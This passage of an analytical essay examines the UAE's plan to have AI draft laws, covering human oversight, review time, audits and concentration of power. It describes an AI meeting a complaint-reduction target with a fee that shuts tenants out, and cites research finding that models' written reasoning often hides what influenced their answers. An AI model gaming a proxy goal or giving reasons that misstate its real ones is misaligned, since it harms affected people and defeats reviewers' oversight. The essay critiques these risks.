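Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this kind of agreement can itself do harm. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work out what it means. They think the problem would remain even if every model chose the same meaning, because the agreement would make a contested choice look like a fact.

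Legislators sometimes leave a term open on purpose. They may be unable to foresee every case, or may agree on a general duty but not its details. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to diplomats who write loose clauses so that states with different interests can sign. Defining the term precisely can reveal that the parties never really agreed, and the deal may collapse.

The same could happen in the UAE, where the rulers of the emirates must ratify federal laws. They might all accept a duty to keep rented homes "fit to live in", although housing differs between Dubai and the smaller emirates. An AI asked to remove vague wording might replace the phrase with a maximum indoor temperature and a list of required fittings. The new text would be easier to enforce, but some rulers might object. It could also leave a tenant with no remedy for a broken lift if lifts weren't on the list.

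Vague wording isn't always deliberate, and tenants often benefit from a precise rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models frequently have to choose one meaning to be useful. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the choice does damage. They describe a check from content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case and people decide the case if the verdicts differ. This would catch some open terms in a bill, but the Thai result suggests it could miss others, because a model may give the same verdict every time on a point that divides experts.

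### A filing fee that nobody pays

AI could make the proposals De Vos warns about, which suit a machine but not a society, even if its data were sound and it misread nothing. Suppose UAE tenants file 10,000 complaints a year, mostly over deposits of around 5,000 dirhams, and filing costs 300 dirhams. The ministry tells an AI system to reduce the number of tenancy disputes, and it proposes a non-refundable filing fee of 20,000 dirhams. Hardly anyone would pay that to recover 5,000, even if certain to win, so complaints might fall to 300 a year. Landlords would soon realise they could keep deposits without consequences, and tenants would lose more money than before.

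The system could propose this without making a legal mistake. The ministry may have the power to set fees, every tenant would understand the clause, and the count of complaints would be accurate. Better knowledge of UAE law wouldn't prevent the proposal, and might help the system find other lawful ways to meet the target, such as a two-week filing deadline.

The instruction is at fault. The ministry wanted landlords and tenants to have less to fight about, but it asked for fewer filed complaints because those are easy to count. Better measurement would help somewhat, since a record of unreturned deposits would show the damage. But a system told to reduce both complaints and unreturned deposits could propose banning deposits, and landlords might then refuse tenants who looked risky.

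The ministry would do better to state its other aims too, such as that tenants with small claims must be able to bring them. Stating aims openly can be politically awkward. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller's argument that policymakers who use machine learning have to make their objectives explicit, which exposes trade-offs and removes some of the flexibility that holds a consensus together. Ministers who all favour "fewer disputes and fair access" may disagree once they have to decide how large a drop in disputes would justify preventing one tenant from bringing a claim.

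A chatbot asked for ideas would probably point out that a 20,000-dirham fee denies people justice, because people have written a lot about court fees. The danger is greater with a system that tests many possible fees and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints. Even then, an official would surely notice a fee of 20,000 dirhams. A rise from 300 to 900 would be much easier to miss because it looks like ordinary cost recovery, and it would mainly deter tenants with the smallest claims.

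## Opaque reasoning, human supervision and guardrails

An AI model is opaque when its users cannot find out why it produced a given output. If such a model proposed a 900-dirham filing fee in a tenancy bill, an official could easily check that the fee was lawful and clearly worded, but could not find out why the model proposed it. The official would need to know the reason to judge whether the fee was a good idea. The tribunal's costs might have tripled, or the model might only have found that higher fees go with fewer complaints.

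### Stated reasons and real ones

If the official asked the model for its reasons, it would probably produce a fluent paragraph about cost recovery. But the model would predict that paragraph like any other text, so the paragraph could fit the proposal well without describing the calculations behind it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more like a record of those calculations, but it can leave out factors that affected the answer.

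In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

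Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The hints were easy to use without any working out, whereas a model that has to weigh tribunal costs against complaint numbers may need to write down more of its reasoning. Still, a reviewer who found no sign in the written reasoning that the AI was just minimising complaints couldn't be sure that it wasn't.

Human drafters also give incomplete reasons. A minister may cite costs to justify a tribunal fee while hoping it will reduce complaints, and colleagues can still ask whether the costs justify the fee. A reviewer can assess an AI's proposal the same way. If the proposal includes the claim that the tribunal's costs have tripled, the reviewer can check the accounts without knowing how the model produced it.

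Opaque reasoning does more harm when the system misses a problem, because there is then no claim to check. The UAE's system will look for gaps in the law, so it will influence which problems officials consider at all. If it flags slow tribunals every month but never flags unreturned deposits, nobody will receive a proposal about deposits to question.

A good record would help, even if the model stayed opaque. If the system logged the instruction it received and the documents and data it used, the reviewer could run the request several times without the complaint figures. If the 900-dirham fee disappeared from the drafts, those figures had probably led the model to include it.

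### The government's replies

The government's replies have mostly concerned who makes the final decision. In May 2025, the General Secretariat of the Cabinet presented the system to more than 120 leaders from federal and local bodies. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the Secretariat told them that human legislators would be responsible for approving and issuing regulations, with AI as "a supporting tool, not a substitute for human diligence". The Secretariat also expected to shorten the legislative cycle "from months to weeks".

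The same presentation included a plan to connect the system directly to government databases so that it could enforce laws immediately. This would make mistakes more harmful. For example, if a badly worded rent cap automatically blocked the registration of valid leases, tenants could suffer before a reviewer or court noticed the error.

A white paper followed in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The General Secretariat produced it with Presight, an AI company in the Abu Dhabi group G42, and the consultancy PwC. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the paper's main safeguard, "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", a framework in which AI assists legislators and people remain the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision". New uses of AI would also be evaluated and piloted before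 the government deployed them.

The white paper proposes to address legal errors with a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole body of law. Pinsent Masons reports that the twin would reveal gaps and conflicts that are hard to find by ordinary means, and that AI would draft new text within limits set by people. The twin would also simulate a law's effects on the economy and society. The simulation would miss any problems missing from its data, such as those of tenants who give up without complaining.

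The published accounts are much more general about bias and explanation. Pinsent Masons lists transparency, human oversight and ethical use among the paper's principles, as well as putting "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". Neither its summary nor the government's release gives a maximum error rate, a test for bias or a rule on what the AI must explain to a reviewer. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* describes "strong safeguards" for human judgment and accountability, but this is not an independent assessment because PwC is helping to design the system.

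Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, went further at a panel in Davos, saying that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" and promising legality, equality and support for due process (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

She gave more details in a speech during Dubai Future Week, which Al Bayan reported on 20 November 2026. The system will use AI agents to find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government aims to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Al Hammadi also kept the target of making the legislative cycle up to 70 percent faster, despite the white paper's principle of putting coherence before speed.

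Her example was a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said that a faster procedure must also be fair, and that applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and contest a wrong or biased decision. This is the most concrete protection against bias that the government has described, but it covers decisions about individuals, not the drafting of laws. A rejected applicant knows about the decision and has a reason to contest it, whereas tenants harmed by a clause in a tenancy law may never learn that an AI proposed it, and many of the people it will affect haven't rented a home yet.

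### What a supervisor needs

For human supervision to be more than a formality, the reviewer needs the authority to reject a draft, enough time and information to judge it, and the willingness to refuse it. The President and the rulers clearly have the authority, but they see a bill only when it is nearly finished, so the specialists will have to catch most errors earlier. The government has said that these specialists will review drafts, but not whether their objections can stop one.

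Reviewers may find it difficult to refuse AI drafts in a government that prizes fast delivery. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) compared how the UAE and Kuwait adopt AI, and included interviews with 19 senior experts and scholars in the UAE. One executive adviser said, "When the AI Office says 'connect', ministries ask 'by when', not 'why.'" The adviser meant this as praise and was talking about data sharing, not legislation, but specialists who review AI drafts have to question the reasons behind them.

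A survey in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Governance Will Define the UAE's Global Leadership Ambitions* supports this concern. Only 17 percent of UAE leaders were asking their AI systems to "show their work", and 62 percent lacked confidence that their AI could pass a basic audit of its decisions. Even so, 72 percent would trust an AI agent to make autonomous decisions in critical business workflows. Officials who review laws may be more careful than business leaders, but the survey is a reason to test whether they are.

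Even a willing reviewer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. However, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

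The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. Even a reviewer who trusts an AI only as much as a human expert can still approve a bad draft.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines work closer to drafting. Law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. But o1-preview introduced some hallucinations, even though the students could have checked for them. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. A good tool may therefore prevent more errors than telling users to be careful, though experienced drafters might catch more than the students did.

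Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and reached a harsher conclusion. Green argued that people often can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of supervision works before they adopt an algorithm. The Regulatory Intelligence Office could get this evidence fairly cheaply by putting known errors into test drafts and counting how many the specialists find. The test should include some harmful but lawful proposals, like the filing fee, because software can't catch those.

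### Less time to review

The target of cutting lawmaking time by 70 percent could undermine supervision even if the reviewers are excellent. Suppose a law now takes 100 days, with 60 for drafting and 40 for review. A 70 percent cut leaves 30 days. Even if AI reduced drafting time to zero, review would shrink from 40 days to 30. If drafting still took 10 days, review would get only 20.

A 70 percent cut in the time it takes to make a law can leave review untouched only if review took up no more than 30 percent of the old process. It probably took up more than that if review includes the time officials spend reaching agreement. Schneier on Security argues that drafting rarely holds up a law, and that most of the time goes on amending the text and bargaining over it, even among a small ruling elite. If drafting took 20 days and review and negotiation took 80, the same cut would remove at least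 50 of the 80 days.

These figures are invented, and the government's target is "up to" 70 percent, so some laws might speed up much less. A shorter process could also include more human checking. If three drafters used to spend 60 days writing a bill and AI now writes the first version, they could spend the next 30 days checking it alongside the usual reviewers, adding 90 working days of scrutiny between them. Schwarcz and colleagues found that AI made the law students more productive in five of the six tasks, so AI could save drafters time. BSA Law also expects AI to detect conflicts between laws, which would leave people more time for questions of policy.

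Whether this happens depends on what officials do with the time they save. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects regulation to change faster under the new system. If the same staff handle twice as many amendments, each one gets half as much attention. Adding staff also can't speed up some parts of review. For example, a landlords' association may need three weeks to consult its members, regardless of how many drafters there are.

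The UAE could protect review by applying its target only to drafting time and setting a minimum review period for every bill. It already seems to update laws quickly enough. Al Hammadi said in Davos that the government had updated 90 percent of federal legislation, while the new system was still in development.

### Guardrails beyond a final signature

BSA Law has proposed more specific guardrails. Besides the bias audits and compulsory human review, it wants a "robust approval record" and independent oversight of the audits. An approval record for the filing fee would show who accepted it, what they changed and what evidence they saw. A bias audit could check many drafts for a pattern that no single draft reveals, such as repeated borrowing from English tenancy rules.

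Albous and colleagues go further and recommend an independent, statutory audit office for government algorithms, with its own budget and annual public reports to the Federal National Council. They also want a public register of high-risk systems, a 30-day comment period before a new system starts, annual audits by outside firms, and a right to an explanation. To pay for this, the government would set aside 5 to 10 percent of its documented savings from AI.

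These measures were designed for automated decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit, so some would need adapting for lawmaking. A register could list every bill that AI helped to draft, along with the data it used and the goal officials gave it. A tenants' group that saw "reduce the number of complaints" in the register could object to the goal before anyone proposed a fee.

So far, the UAE has publicly adopted the principle that people make the decisions, and has described a staged process for introducing new uses of AI. Its 2024 national AI charter has 12 principles, including transparency, human oversight and reducing bias. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) describes the charter as non-binding. Albous and colleagues found a similar weakness in the UAE's national AI strategy, which discusses fairness and accountability at length but doesn't require impact audits,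 external oversight boards or fines.

The government does not appear to have announced an independent audit office or a public register for the lawmaking system. The Regulatory Intelligence Office couldn't easily be the auditor, since it is building the system. Chowdhry, a lawyer, infers from the white paper that the UAE has "kill switches" and audit trails in mind, but this inference is not a government commitment.

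Even strict rules for the official system would miss some uses of AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in a Lawfare essay, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), that AI-made legislation requires no change in procedure. A single assistant or lobbyist can ask a chatbot for a draft, and an approval record would cover that draft only if staff had to disclose it.

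### The same rulers, with better tools

In a separate essay, first published in Foreign Policy in May 2025, security technologist Schneier and data scientist Sanders call the worries about invented facts and inhumane laws legitimate, but think the main danger of the UAE's plan is that powerful people will use AI to advance their own interests. The UAE's hereditary rulers would gain new tools to write and enforce the policies they already prefer.

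The argument depends on how much detail AI can handle. A team of drafters can write only a limited number of special cases into a law, but AI could write thousands, which would let whoever directs it choose the outcome in each. AI could also hide those choices. Schneier and Sanders borrow the term "microlegislation" from the political scientist Amy McKay for loopholes that readers may not notice until the law takes effect.

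Suppose the 5 percent rent cap exempts buildings that opened before 2015 and have a shared cooling plant above a certain capacity. The only buildings that qualify might belong to one well-connected developer, even though the exemption sounds like a technical rule about energy costs. The clause would cite the right articles and contradict nothing. Human supervision wouldn't help if the supervisors had asked for the exemption, because the AI would have done what they wanted.

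A reader commenting on *AI-Generated Law* (2025), the version of the essay on the blog Schneier on Security, objected that a ruler with few legal limits on his power hardly needs AI to get his way. This is a good point about rulers, who could exempt the developer openly. Hidden clauses are more useful to people who have to get a bill past someone else, such as a ministry that wants to favour a company without the Cabinet noticing. Honest and careful review higher up would still be an obstacle for them. Another reader suggested that opponents could use AI to find the loopholes, which would work best if the government published bills before they became law.

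Schneier and Sanders don't think the plan has to concentrate power. They are most interested in its promise of "interactive platforms" where residents can comment on legislation. In November 2026, Al Hammadi included public opinion among the system's inputs, but officials would still decide how much weight to give it.

Supporters of the plan see concentrated authority partly as an advantage. Hesham Elrafei, the drafter who contrasted the UAE's approach with slow parliaments, told The Telegraph that the approach was "faster, clearer, and based on solving real problems", Dillon reports. Elrafei has inside knowledge of the work but is not a detached observer. A profile from Ciarb, the arbitrators' institute, lists Elrafei as legal counsel at "ADJD", presumably the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department.

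McBride also noted the UAE's capacity to experiment. Its regulations lab lets companies test new technology that existing law blocks or doesn't cover. According to Al Bayan, self-driving vehicles were tested in the lab and now operate commercially, while the Cabinet prepares a decision to regulate them. A government that can change laws in weeks can also repair a bad one that quickly, while a divided parliament might take years.

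This works only if someone notices the failure and can safely report it. A self-driving car crash is hard to miss, but a tenant who decides not to pay 900 dirhams to recover a small deposit does not appear in the tribunal's figures, so the experiment would look like a success. The debates that Elrafei regards as delay are one way for such people to be heard.

Albous and colleagues want the UAE to keep its speed and add outside scrutiny, because they think its weakness is legitimacy, not delivery. Their proposed audit office would fit that aim, since much of its work would happen after a system was running. But it would report to the Federal National Council, which can't block a bill. Publishing the office's findings would probably have more effect than reporting them to the Council, if residents and journalists felt free to use them.
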